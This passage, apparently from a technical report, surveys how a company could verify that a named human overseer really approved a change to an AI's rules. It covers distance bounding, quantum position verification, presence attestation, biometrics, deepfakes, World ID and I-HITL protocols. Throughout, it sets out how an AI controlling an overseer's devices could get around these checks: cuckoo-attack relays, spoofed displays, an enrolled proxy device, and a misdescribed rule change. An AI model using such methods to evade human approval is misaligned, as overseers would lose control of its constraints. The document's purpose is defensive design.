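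The choice of definition can also reverse a result. In 2018, Chothia and colleagues reported that Hancke and Kuhn's protocol resisted terrorist fraud, but both 2019 analyses found the attack. Chothia and colleagues had modelled a key holder who performs a fixed set of operations for the accomplice but never directly reveals a secret. Debant and colleagues argue that no fixed list of operations can cover every useful kind of help.

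A protocol can pass analysis in a symbolic model and still be unsafe on a real device, because the model leaves out individual bits and noise. Swiss-Knife passed both analyses, but a key holder can get around its defence by supplying registers that contain errors. The modified version of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol passed Debant and colleagues' tests for mafia fraud and terrorist fraud, although an outsider can extract its key one bit at a time.

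The failures include Mastercard's PayPass contactless payment protocol and the MIFARE Plus chip used in employee and campus cards, both widely used. Toro Pozo designed and verified repairs for both, but stopping terrorist fraud in PayPass requires larger changes to the payment standard than stopping the other attacks. Debant and colleagues suggest that a bank might even want to allow this fraud, since a cardholder could then let someone else make a single payment, but an approval room exists to prevent that kind of delegation.

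### When location is the only credential

A company might try to avoid the problem of shared keys by checking a device's location instead. Several readers around the room would measure their distance to whatever replies and accept only a device at the right spot. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that if position is the only credential, no protocol using ordinary, non-quantum messages can withstand several attackers working together.

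To see why, suppose every reader is more than 3 m from the spot where the overseer should stand. The attackers place a small device on the straight line from each reader to the spot, 3 m short of the spot. A message from a reader reaches the device on that reader's line 10 ns before it would reach the spot. That device shares the message with the others, adding short delays so that they all have it exactly 20 ns after it first arrived. This is always enough time, because no two devices are more than 6 m apart.

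Every attacking device therefore receives what an honest device at the spot would receive, but 10 ns later. It calculates the same reply and sends it to its own reader 10 ns late. Because it is 3 m closer to that reader, the reply takes 10 ns less to travel and arrives exactly when an honest device's reply would. The readers' measurements therefore cannot distinguish the attacking devices from an honest one.

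The attackers need no more devices than there are readers. They only run the honest device's program, so they don't have to solve any hard mathematical problem. Stronger encryption therefore doesn't help, and the theorem holds even if the attackers have limited computing power.

Chandran and colleagues found an exception in the *bounded retrieval model*, where attackers can't capture all of a very large broadcast. In the simplest version, the prover stands between two verifiers. One sends a huge random string and the other sends a short key that selects parts of it, timed so that both reach the claimed position together. A device at that position can pick out the right parts immediately. Attackers nearer the first verifier have to decide what to keep before the key reaches them, and attackers nearer the second can't get an answer back in time.

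The exception depends on strong assumptions. *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) points out that the original proof also forbids attackers from processing several incoming strings together. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues show in the paper that removing this restriction for simple one-round protocols would settle a long-standing open problem about how much people must communicate to calculate something together. They can avoid the difficulty by treating a hash function as perfectly random, or by letting the prover read all of its input.

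The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to keyed distance bounding because the honest device has a key that the attackers lack. As long as A keeps the key secret, devices placed around the room can't calculate A's replies. If A decides to help the attackers, that advantage disappears, and the company faces an attack called terrorist fraud.

### Quantum position verification

The attack on position-only protocols requires each device to keep a message and share it with the others. No one can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so researchers hoped that quantum messages would prevent the attack.

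In a simple scheme, one verifier sends a quantum bit, or qubit, such as a polarized photon. Another verifier sends an ordinary bit that specifies which of two measurements to make. The qubit and the bit reach the claimed position at the same time, and the prover there makes the measurement and immediately sends the result to both verifiers. An attacker who measures the qubit before learning which measurement to make may destroy the information. If the attacker waits, or forwards the qubit to a partner, the answer will reach one of the verifiers too late.

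*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) proved that this works against attackers who share no *entanglement*, a quantum link between particles that makes their measurement results correlated. Such attackers pass a round with a probability of at most about 0.89, so their chance of passing 100 rounds is below 1 in 100,000. But the paper also proved that attackers who share enough entanglement can break any scheme that relies on position alone. Its general attack needs an enormous amount of entanglement, though later work reduced the amount from doubly exponential to exponential. *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (2026) notes that this attack works even if the attackers exchange only ordinary messages.

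Designers therefore try to make cheating require much more entanglement than attackers could plausibly maintain. Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues built such a protocol in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026). An honest prover handles one weak laser pulse and 40 ordinary bits per round, and the number of entangled pairs an attacker needs grows with the number of ordinary bits. Two verifiers 2 km apart located the prover to within 75 m. A 117 ns memory lookup caused nearly half of that uncertainty.

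*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did not require trusting the quantum equipment. Verifiers 195 m apart checked for correlations that separate devices could not produce without entanglement. The team ran the protocol 335 times over two days, for two or four minutes each time, and capped the chance of a successful attack at 2⁻⁶⁴. They could place the prover within a region about 2.5 times shorter than the best possible with a non-quantum protocol. However, the experiment covered only attackers with very little or no entanglement before each trial, and it still required trusted clocks and recording equipment.

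The proofs may also rest on unstated assumptions. *Efficient Multi-basis Quantum Position Verification Secure against Generalized Adversaries* (Kon, Primaatmaja and colleagues, 2025) identifies several in earlier analyses and proposes a way to remove them.

Even a perfect quantum scheme would not catch A. It would show only that a suitable device is in the right place, and A's proxy is in the approval room, so the proxy could pass without help from abroad. Buhrman and colleagues mention a variant by Adrian Kent in which the prover also shares a secret key with the verifiers. That could tie the position to A, but it is secure only if the attacker doesn't know the key, and A can give the key to the proxy.

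## Presence attestation: checking which device is answering

The company can use distance bounding and position verification to find out where a device is, but an overseer also needs to know what is running on the device in their own hands. Suppose A reads and approves version 13 on an office tablet whose operating system the AI may control. The tablet's security hardware can start a small approval program and protect it from all other software. A can believe what this program shows, but when it isn't running, the AI can display a perfect imitation of it.

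Attestation can show what software a device has loaded, but it doesn't by itself show which device is answering. The tablet's security chip records a hash of each program as it loads and, on request, signs those records together with a fresh nonce. A can't check a signature by eye, so a second device that A trusts sends the nonce and checks the reply. The manufacturer's certificate shows only that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, which could be in any machine.

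### The cuckoo attack

An AI that controls the tablet can forward the nonce to another machine that has a genuine chip and runs the correct approval program. The remote chip signs an accurate report about its own machine, and the tablet passes the report to A's trusted device. The check succeeds even though the tablet is showing A whatever the AI chooses. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) named this the *cuckoo attack*, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

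Parno expressed the situation in formal logic and found that the usual assumptions imply the computer is both trustworthy and untrustworthy. The faulty assumption is that a computer's own report of which chip it contains can be trusted.

Disconnecting the tablet from the network doesn't solve the problem. The chips Parno studied, Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), resist software attacks but not physical ones. An attacker could extract the private key from their own TPM and load it into the malware in advance, so the malware could imitate that TPM offline. Distance bounding was also impractical because a TPM took half a second or more to produce a signature, long enough for light to circle the Earth about four times.

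### A direct connection or a known key

Parno proposed two kinds of remedy, one of which is a hardware connection that malware can't intercept, such as a port wired directly to the chip. An ordinary USB port isn't enough, because software on the computer controls what the port can reach. Parno considered a dedicated port the most secure option but thought manufacturers were unlikely to agree on one soon.

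The other remedy is cryptographic. If A learns the chip's public key from a reliable source, a reply from any other chip will fail the check. The manufacturer could print a short code for the key on the case, which Parno preferred among the options that seemed deployable. On a public machine, however, an attacker could cover the code with a different one.

A company can avoid relying on labels by recording each tablet's key at enrolment. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a similar system for servers, in which an organization issues a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. Checking the certificate adds about 5 ms to attestation, but it shows only that the processor belongs to the organization. If the company accepted a report from any of its own tablets, the AI could answer a check of A's tablet with a report from B's.

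Some security hardware has no permanent key to record. As De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020) explain in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, it protects privacy by using short-lived keys and proving only that each one came from a genuine chip.

### The existence check and the residence check

*Presence attestation* lets a person check a device without already knowing its key. In *Presence Attestation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2017) divide it into two checks. The existence check establishes that some genuine security hardware is taking part, and the residence check establishes that this hardware is inside the device in front of the person.

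The person needs a trusted computer, the checking computer, to do the cryptography. The device needs a *trust anchor*, the first program its security hardware launches, which then protects the approval program. Zhang and colleagues assume that malware may control the operating system but can't alter the trust anchor or extract the chip's keys.

The existence check has four steps:

1. The checking computer verifies the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's public keys.
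2. It generates a random number and a new secret key, k, encrypts both so that only that chip can read them, and sends them to the tablet.
3. The chip decrypts them. It then signs the random number together with a hash of the trust anchor, calculated using k.
4. The checking computer verifies the signature and confirms that the hash matches the trust anchor it expects.

The checking computer and the trust anchor now share k, which the malware carrying their messages can't read. But in a cuckoo attack, the trust anchor that has k is on the remote machine.

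In the residence check, the trust anchor therefore reports something about its physical surroundings. It authenticates the report with k, so malware can't change it on the way. A or the checking computer then decides whether the report fits the tablet's actual surroundings. The trust anchor has to read the camera or other sensor directly. Programs protected by Intel's SGX, a widely used security feature, can't serve as the trust anchor because SGX gives them no secure access to such equipment.

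### Checking a scene or a location

In the *scene-based* version, A picks something nearby, such as a random number written on paper, and photographs it with the tablet. The trust anchor blocks other software from writing to the memory that receives the camera's data, then takes the image directly from that memory. The checking computer displays the photo, and A confirms that it shows the right object. In a cuckoo attack, the trust anchor would receive its image from the remote machine's camera, and the malware could not replace that image with A's photo.

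The *location-based* version requires less effort. The trust anchor reads the tablet's GPS position in the same protected way, the checking computer marks it on a map, and A confirms that the position is correct.

Both versions stop an attacker who has only software, but not one who can put equipment around the remote machine. A screen in front of the remote camera could show A's scene, and a transmitter could imitate GPS signals. Zhang and colleagues hoped that lighting and reflections would reveal the screen, but De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues thought an ordinary user could not tell the difference. GPS is also accurate to within 5 to 10 m at best, so an accomplice's tablet in the next office would pass without any false signals.

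### Timing a camera

The *sight-based* version is the only one designed to resist attackers who use cameras and screens. A points the tablet's camera at the checking computer, which displays a random image. The trust anchor measures how long the image takes to arrive and sends that time back with the image. The checking computer subtracts its own processing time and the network delay, then compares the result with a limit. To relay the image, an attacker has to photograph it, display it on another screen and photograph it again, which takes longer.

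In the prototype, the screen took 16 ms to draw an image and the camera took 33 ms to deliver one. If the camera had just started a frame when the image appeared, there was an added wait of up to 33 ms. An honest device therefore needs at most 16 + 33 + 33 = 82 ms. A relay using the same equipment needs at least two screen cycles and two camera cycles, or 98 ms, even with no waiting and an instantaneous network. Measuring a difference of this size doesn't require the nanosecond clocks used in radio ranging.

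In a stronger, two-way version, the tablet and the checking computer each have a camera facing the other's screen. A relay then has to copy images in both directions, and repeating the exchange adds to the delay. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on a small development board with a webcam and simulated the relays with consumer cameras that had live displays.

| Version | Honest device | Limit | Relayed image |
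|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 50–82 ms | 82 ms | 110–164 ms |
| Two-way, one round | 109–156 ms | 164 ms | 220–275 ms |

All 50 honest runs of each version passed, and the checking computer detected every relay. An attacker with faster equipment could do better. Against the one-way version, a faster screen reduces the guaranteed gap between the slowest honest device and the quickest relay. The two-way version can detect even a relay whose equipment adds no delay, but only if the honest devices' screens take longer per image than their cameras. A typical phone screen paired with a camera running at 120 frames per second would meet this condition, but the prototype's screens took 16 ms and its cameras 33 ms. By the researchers' formula, an attacker whose screen and camera together took less than 17 ms could pass the prototype's check with lucky timing.

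An accomplice device that can see the checking computer's screen directly doesn't need a relay. Zhang and colleagues concede that someone standing next to the user could defeat the check with their own device. B's tablet, propped up on the same table and controlled by the AI, could do the same.

The automated steps are fairly quick. The existence check took about 1 second on the development board, or 5 seconds with a longer, more secure key. The sight-based exchanges then took 0.13 to 0.2 seconds, the location check about 0.4 seconds and the scene check less than 0.03 seconds. These figures exclude the time people need to position the devices and compare images. The researchers did no user study, and Ding and Tsudik still listed user studies as future work in *Initializing trust in smart devices via presence attestation* (2018). The error rates therefore don't show how often a hurried overseer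 would approve the wrong photo or map.

### Timing the chip

Even if a user has recorded a chip's key, a different device can still relay challenges to that chip. In *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), Fink, Sherman and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces a public kiosk with an imposter. The imposter forwards each challenge to the real kiosk, whose chip answers using the key the user expects.

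Their defence uses a smart card that the user carries. The card sends the kiosk's TPM a series of attestation requests and compares the total time with measurements made earlier in a safe setting. If the signatures and timing are right, the card releases a passphrase to show the user that the kiosk has passed. Otherwise it releases a different passphrase as a warning.

In the tests, 200 requests to the TPM took about 149 seconds, a long wait at a kiosk. The researchers calculated that an added delay of more than about 0.8 ms would stand out from normal variation. To stay below that, an attacker would need a connection of at least 14.8 gigabits per second. Wireless links of the time were slower, so the attacker would have to use a cable, which the user might notice.

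That calculation used only the largest group of similar timings. Some honest TPM runs took 4 ms longer, and the smart-card runs fell into two groups 0.6 seconds apart. A limit loose enough to accept both groups would give an attacker hundreds of times longer than 0.8 ms. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are likely, and they tested the card and the TPM separately rather than as a complete system.

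Timing works better with security hardware that can run custom programs. In *ProximiTEE*, Dhar, Puddu and colleagues (2018) attach a small trusted device to the computer and use it to check a program protected by SGX. As in Brands and Chaum's protocol, the timed part uses only fast operations such as XOR. Puddu's doctoral thesis reports that honest replies averaged 185 microseconds, compared with 264 for a simulated relay one network hop away. Over repeated measurements, this gap was large enough for the check to accept nearly every honest computer while keeping the calculated chance of a successful relay negligible.

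Timing can't detect a stolen attestation key, because malware that has the key can run on the computer itself and imitate the chip. Such theft is no longer a remote possibility. Sakurai describes two 2025 attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with physical access to a server inserts a device between its processor and memory to extract secrets. On processors that keep the attestation key in main memory, including those with SGX, the attacker can take the key and forge reports.

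A stolen key would also defeat presence attestation. If the checking computer accepted the stolen key, malware on A's tablet could decrypt k and authenticate any photo, position or time. Recording the company's own chips in advance would help, because a key stolen from an outside machine would not match any of them.

### Root-of-trust identification

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues formally defined the problem. They call the protected component a *root of trust*, and *root-of-trust identification* means determining whether a particular public key came from the root of trust inside a particular physical device. A protocol is *complete* if it almost always accepts when the key did come from that device. It is *secure* if the probability of accepting a key from anywhere else is negligible. Distance bounding doesn't meet this definition by itself, because two devices may be within range.

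The researchers also argue that the problem affects any equipment a machine can use to deliver a challenge, such as a cable, camera or screen, because an attacker's machine with the same equipment can deliver the challenge to a remote device. They use a person's fingerprint as the challenge instead because it is hard to copy during the check.

First, A presses a finger on the checking computer's sensor. That computer picks a random number and locks it in a *fuzzy vault*, which a similar enough fingerprint can open. A then presses the same finger on the tablet, whose sensor connects directly to the security hardware. The hardware opens the vault, recovers the number and signs it. In a cuckoo attack, the remote hardware never receives A's fingerprint, so it can't recover the number.

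The vault hides the number in the ten coefficients of a polynomial, which describes a curve. It stores twenty points from the fingerprint that lie on the curve, mixed with 200 random decoys that don't. Any ten correct points determine the curve and reveal the number. A second reading of the finger will differ slightly from the first, but it should still pick out enough correct points.

With these settings, the prototype accepted almost no mismatched fingerprints in tests on a public database, but it recognized only 80% of matching ones. About one honest attempt in five would therefore fail, far from the "almost always" in the definition, although A could try again. An attacker who had copied A's fingerprint beforehand could also defeat the check. A can use any finger, or ask someone else to provide a fingerprint, which makes it harder for the attacker to know which one to copy.

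### What the check proves, and to whom

The fingerprint check works with anyone's finger, so it identifies the tablet but not the person using it. The scene, location and sight-based checks have the same limit. They show A that the right hardware is active in A's tablet, but they don't show a remote verifier that A, or any living person, is there. A proxy in the approval room could carry out the same steps.

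Zhang and colleagues' presence attestation is evidence about the device. It is easy to confuse with "human presence attestation", the term *A-Tag* (2026) uses for a system that checks for a live person before a device signs a file, so that others can tell a person was involved.

Presence attestation can still help the company enrol A's tablet. Ding and Tsudik argue that it is mainly useful for setting up a lasting secure connection to the device. The checking computer can record the tablet's key after a successful check, which supports the second claim on the ladder, that the key is in a known device. Hardware that uses short-lived keys would need a new check for each session.

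Presence attestation depends on a trustworthy checking computer. If the AI controls that computer, the AI can make it report success whatever the tablet sends, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case to future work. But if A always has a trustworthy computer with a screen, A could read and sign version 13 on it instead. Presence attestation is more useful if the company keeps one well-guarded checking computer and uses it to enrol devices that overseers then take elsewhere.

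## Checking that a living person, and the right one, is there

Presence attestation can confirm that A's tablet contains the right security hardware, but the tablet may work for anyone who picks it up. To attribute an approval to A, the company needs evidence that something physical happened at the device, that a living human did it, and that the human was A. Common products provide different parts of this evidence. For example, a touch sensor detects an action but doesn't identify who performed it, and a camera may recognize A's face even when A has done nothing.

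### What a touch proves

Many hardware security keys won't sign until somebody touches a metal contact. Most follow WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in with a key pair instead of a password. WebAuthn is part of a set of specifications called FIDO2. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) calls the touch a *test of user presence*. The key records the result as a yes or no in the data it signs. By definition, the test doesn't use a fingerprint, PIN or anything else that could distinguish one user from another.

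The touch doesn't have to come from a person either. In 2021, the internet company Cloudflare began an experiment that let website visitors touch a security key instead of solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*, Meunier presented the touch as a way to prove that a visitor is human, but conceded that a drinking bird, a toy that dips its beak into water, could pass the test if it could press the sensor.

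Whalen, Meunier and colleagues argued more fully in *Let The Right One In* (2022) that a physical interaction, such as a touch or a look, is the smallest task that separates a human from a bot. Puzzles had become harder for people as software got better at solving them, whereas a touch takes no thought. In 1,896 sessions of a public demonstration, about half the attempts succeeded, and completing the task took 10.6 seconds, roughly half as long as a picture puzzle. But they too acknowledged that an automated device can defeat a touch sensor, and cited a 2020 blog post about pressing security keys by machine.

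Meunier answered that the bird could work only as fast as the key produces signatures, which is slower than the commercial services that already solve CAPTCHAs for a fee. That limit is a reasonable defence for a website, where the harm comes from many automated visits. It doesn't help with a constraint change, because the AI's proxy needs only one touch to approve version 13.

Adding a CAPTCHA would not help much. When Breckenridge and colleagues tested whether agents could take over an Amazon account, the researchers stopped 23 of the 500 runs at a CAPTCHA to comply with Amazon's terms. They expected that the agent could have solved it every time.

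WebAuthn lets a program on an ordinary computer act as the security key, and the program may accept a click in a dialog box instead of a physical touch. According to a comment in the working group's discussion *Can we document protections (if any) around userHandle (with user-verification)?*, such programs may be unable to collect user presence securely. If A used one on a laptop controlled by the AI, the AI could supply the click. The company would therefore have to accept only hardware keys and use attestation to verify them.

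Touching a security key shows only that something pressed its contact, but some coverage claims much more. In July 2026, the manufacturer Yubico released security-key firmware for approving the actions of AI agents. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 ships hardware-backed authorization for AI agent workflows* described the touch as proof "that a human consciously authorized that specific action". The section on tying the approval to the exact change covers whether the person read the request.

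### PINs and fingerprints

WebAuthn also has a stricter test called *user verification*, in which the device checks a PIN, password or biometric, such as a fingerprint, before it uses the private key. The company's verifier again receives only a yes or no.

Requiring A's PIN as well as a touch stops the drinking bird, which can't enter the PIN, but is less effective against an AI that controls A's laptop. Many security keys have no keypad, so A types the PIN on the laptop, where the AI can read it. The AI then needs only a touch, which A may provide while trying to log in to something else. A fingerprint sensor built into the key avoids this weakness because the reading never passes through the laptop.

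According to W3C, user verification doesn't identify the user to the verifier. If the same key passes the test twice, that indicates the same "user", but this user may be several people who share a PIN or have each registered a fingerprint on the same device. If A's assistant has registered a finger on A's key, the company gets the same result whichever of them uses it. W3C also tells websites not to rely on the result the first time a key reports it, and recommends authorizing that first use with another equally strong check. The evidence that a fingerprint belongs to A therefore has to come from enrolment, which the section on who counts as an overseer discusses.

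Recognizing A also doesn't show that A did anything. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) points out that a phone's front camera can capture the owner's face while the owner is using the phone for something else. A system that relies on face recognition must therefore require an explicit action, such as pressing a button. Even that doesn't show that A acted freely, since an attacker could force A to look at the camera and press the button.

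### How often a biometric match is wrong

Two readings of the same finger are never identical, so a biometric system can't require an exact match, as a PIN check does. Instead, it scores how similar a new reading is to the stored one and accepts any score above a threshold. The *false match rate*, often called the false-accept rate, is how often the system accepts the wrong person. The *false non-match rate*, or false-reject rate, is how often it rejects the right one. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but rejects more genuine users, who can usually try again.

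NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. It also requires systems with liveness detection (explained below) to turn off biometric login after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a stranger who used all 100 would get in about 1% of the time.

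NIST warns that the false match rate doesn't account for a stranger who deliberately impersonates A, and that biometrics aren't secrets. An attacker can photograph A's face or lift A's fingerprints from a glass. NIST therefore allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device, so that a copy of A's fingerprint is useless without A's key. It also requires services to offer an alternative that doesn't use biometrics. If the company accepted a PIN as that alternative, an approval would no longer show that A's finger was on the sensor.

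The US Department of Homeland Security recently tested 16 companies' systems for comparing selfies with the photos on identity documents, a common way to enrol people remotely. The tests involved 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five systems met all the department's goals, while three rejected more than half of genuine matches, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* (January 2026).

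For the median system, the false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the person being impersonated. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates in that test. Shufti, one of the five best performers, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000, although its overall rate was below 1 in 10,000. An attacker who recruits someone to pose as A will presumably choose a person who looks like A, so the company should ask suppliers for the false match rate among demographically similar people.

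### A fake in front of the sensor and a false signal behind it

Matching A's face doesn't show that A is there, because a good photograph of A may also match. *Liveness detection* is meant to determine whether a living person is in front of the sensor. Active systems prompt the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones only analyse the image.

The technical name is *presentation attack detection*, and the international test standard is ISO/IEC 30107-3. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device, such as holding a mask or a screen up to the camera.

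*Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) places injection attacks, which insert false data behind the sensor, under a different standard, CEN/TS 18099. BSI's *Biometric data injection attack detection* confirms that a laboratory using that standard does no presentation-attack testing. A product can therefore pass one test without being tested against the other kind of attack.

A supplier's certificate for presentation attacks would therefore not cover an AI that controls A's laptop and alters the webcam's video. The defence is to check where the data came from as well as what it shows. NIST recommends that the verifier confirm the integrity of the sensor and its device, for instance through signed attestation. When a central server does the matching, NIST requires the sensor or device to be authenticated. It prefers matching on the user's own device, because an attack on a central server could affect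 many people at once.

The standards for injection are newer. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) is a European specification approved provisionally for three years. An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in June 2026. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* describes how ISO formed a joint group of biometrics and security specialists to write it, because injection is partly a computer security problem. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, had added criteria for detecting injection.

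### How well liveness detection works

Homeland Security also tested how often 18 liveness systems accepted a fake or rejected a real person. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covered the results in March 2026. Of the 12 passive systems, eight met the department's minimum standard for accepting real people, but only one met the standard for catching fakes. That system, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7% of fakes and rejected less than 0.5% of real people.

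Three of the six active systems met the minimum for catching fakes. One accepted no fakes but rejected about 6% of real people, over the 5% limit. Another, from Idemia Public Security, met every minimum requirement, accepting 3.3% of fakes and rejecting 4.8% of real people. It took users an average of 23 seconds.

An error rate of a few percent is more serious when an attacker can try again. NIST recommends that fewer than 7% of presentation attacks succeed, and lets a system with adequate liveness detection allow ten consecutive failures before it imposes a delay. A mask with an independent 7% chance on each attempt would have about an even chance of getting through within ten attempts. For a change as important as a new rule file, the company could set a much lower limit on failed attempts and have someone investigate after a few.

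These were tests of fakes presented to a phone. They don't measure how the same products would handle synthetic video inserted behind the camera.

### Synthetic faces and voices

Spotting a synthetic face or voice often falls to people. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

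The police believed that the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage, and said that the fake executives mostly gave instructions without conversing. A few unexpected questions might have exposed them, but this is a poor defence against newer systems that can respond in real time. The missing check was independent confirmation before the money moved. A call to a number the employee already had, or a signature from the finance chief's enrolled device, would have provided a check that didn't depend on anyone recognizing a fake.

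People have a limited ability to detect cloned voices by ear. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, volunteers judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and identified a synthetic voice as synthetic only about 60% of the time.

Software also has trouble detecting fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors' scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Generators have improved considerably since 2024, so a detector that did well on this collection may do worse on current fakes.

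NIST prohibits voice matching for authentication but permits face matching with liveness detection. If the company approved version 13 on the basis of a phone call from A, it would be relying on evidence that US government systems may not use even to log someone in. A video call through A's laptop would be only slightly better evidence.

### Personhood credentials

If faces and voices are becoming easier to fake, one response is to check once, under good conditions, that someone is a person, and give them a credential to use later. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out this idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, perhaps a government or a private organization, confirms that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one.

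Cryptography gives the person a different pseudonym at each website. A website can recognize a returning credential holder and refuse them a second account. Websites can't track the person by comparing pseudonyms, and the issuer can't see where they use the credential. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a person at an in-person appointment or forge well-designed cryptographic proofs.

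Supporters see this as a way to limit large numbers of fake accounts without making everyone reveal their name. A person running a thousand bots would still get only one credential from each issuer. People could also use their credentials to vouch for AI assistants, so that a website's operator would know an accountable human was behind an automated visitor.

These strengths are mostly irrelevant to constraint changes, because the credential is designed to conceal which human holds it, and the company needs to know that the human was A. The credential also doesn't show that its holder is acting now. The appointment may have been years ago, and a program with access to the credential could produce the proof today. Adler and colleagues recognized that people might sell or lend their credentials, and discussed ways to discourage it.

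### World ID and its tools for agents

World ID is the best-known system of this kind. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, uses a camera-equipped sphere called the Orb to photograph a person's irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with those of earlier applicants, and the person receives a credential only if the code is new. Breckenridge and colleagues note that some users can establish uniqueness with a national identity document instead, but as of October 2026 only people from 17 countries could do this.

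In March 2026, World announced AgentKit, which links an AI agent's digital wallet to a verified human. A website can then check that the agent is acting for a real person. Because the person has delegated to the agent, the link isn't evidence that they approved any particular action.

World's other tool, a software package called Human in the Loop, comes closer to what the company needs. It blocks an agent's action until it receives a World ID proof. But Breckenridge and colleagues found that it never shows the person the action itself on a display the agent can't manipulate. The World app shows a description written by the agent, and nothing ties the proof to that description. An agent could describe version 13 as a spelling correction and receive a valid proof. An unreleased revision replaces the proof with an ordinary World ID login, which doesn't show the action either.

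A World ID user can also register a second device that the agent controls. From then on, the agent can respond in the person's place, and the service can't detect the substitution. The section on proving approval through a computer the AI may control explains which devices prevent this.

Privacy critics object to collecting iris data at all. People can't replace their eyes the way they can replace a stolen password, and a system that allows one credential per person has to compare each newcomer with everyone already registered. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning people there in May 2024, after finding its collection of face and iris images unnecessary and excessive. A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had gathered there, partly because it had offered people cryptocurrency in return for consent.

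World replies that the Orb deletes its images after sending them to the user's phone, and that several organizations hold separate encrypted fragments of each iris code, so none of them can read it alone. This reduces the damage from a leak, but if many services came to require a World ID, people who couldn't or wouldn't enrol would lose access to them, and whoever controlled the registry would have great power. Adler and colleagues raised similar concerns about personhood credentials in general and recommended having several issuers.

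A website with millions of anonymous visitors might decide that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. The company already knows its five overseers by name and can meet them in person, so it does not need to compare A's irises with those of millions of strangers. The comparison also would not show whether A approved version 13.

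## Proving approval through a computer the AI may control

A fingerprint can show that A was at the device, but A still reads the request and sends the answer through a laptop that the AI may control. Breckenridge and colleagues worked out what A needs besides the laptop before the company can rely on the approval. They call a protocol that meets these needs *inalienable human-in-the-loop*, or I-HITL, because the AI can't take the approval step away from the human. The stronger version also prevents the human from giving that step away.

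### Communicating through a dishonest computer

The theory builds on earlier work about online banking and internet voting, where people also have to use computers they can't trust. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) models four parties: a human, a dishonest computer, an honest server and an honest device. The human can read, compare and copy messages and make up random ones, but can't encrypt or sign anything without the device.

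The device can be as simple as a sheet of paper. In one voting system, the election authority gives each voter a sheet with a random code beside each candidate's name. The voter types the chosen candidate's code into an ordinary computer, and the authority matches the code to the candidate. The code doesn't reveal the vote to the computer, and the computer can't switch the vote because it doesn't have the other codes. Such a sheet covers only the choices known at the time of printing, so it wouldn't help A approve the exact wording of a new rule.

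A device with a small screen can handle new messages. A types a message into the laptop, which passes it to the device. The device displays the message next to a short authentication code, which it calculates from the message and a secret key it shares with the server. If the message is correct, A types the code into the laptop, which sends the message and code to the server. The AI can read the message, but if it changes a word, the code no longer matches.

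This is enough for a constraint change, because the wording of version 13 doesn't have to be secret from the AI. Secrecy is harder. Basin and colleagues proved that a person who wants to send an arbitrary message without the computer learning it must enter the message directly into the device.

They identified every arrangement of links that makes secure communication possible. However, they assumed that any direct link between the device and the human or the server was already secure, and let the device and the server share keys from the start. Breckenridge and colleagues asked how those links become secure when the AI may interfere with enrolment and the human may want the AI to do the approving.

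### The model and its two requirements

In the I-HITL model, A is the human and the laptop is the platform. The company's verifier and enforcement point together form the *service*. A and the service can't communicate directly, but A may have a trusted device. Each channel between two parties has one of four labels, depending on what the AI can do to its messages.

| Channel | Can the AI read messages? | Can the AI insert false ones? |
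|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

The AI can delay or block messages on all four, so no protocol can promise that A's approval will arrive.

A protocol starts with enrolment, which gives the service a key for checking approvals. Each later approval gives the service a proof, which it checks against that key and the message. The protocol is *complete* if the service accepts the proof whenever everyone follows the rules and A approves the message. Without this requirement, a service that rejected everything would count as perfectly secure.

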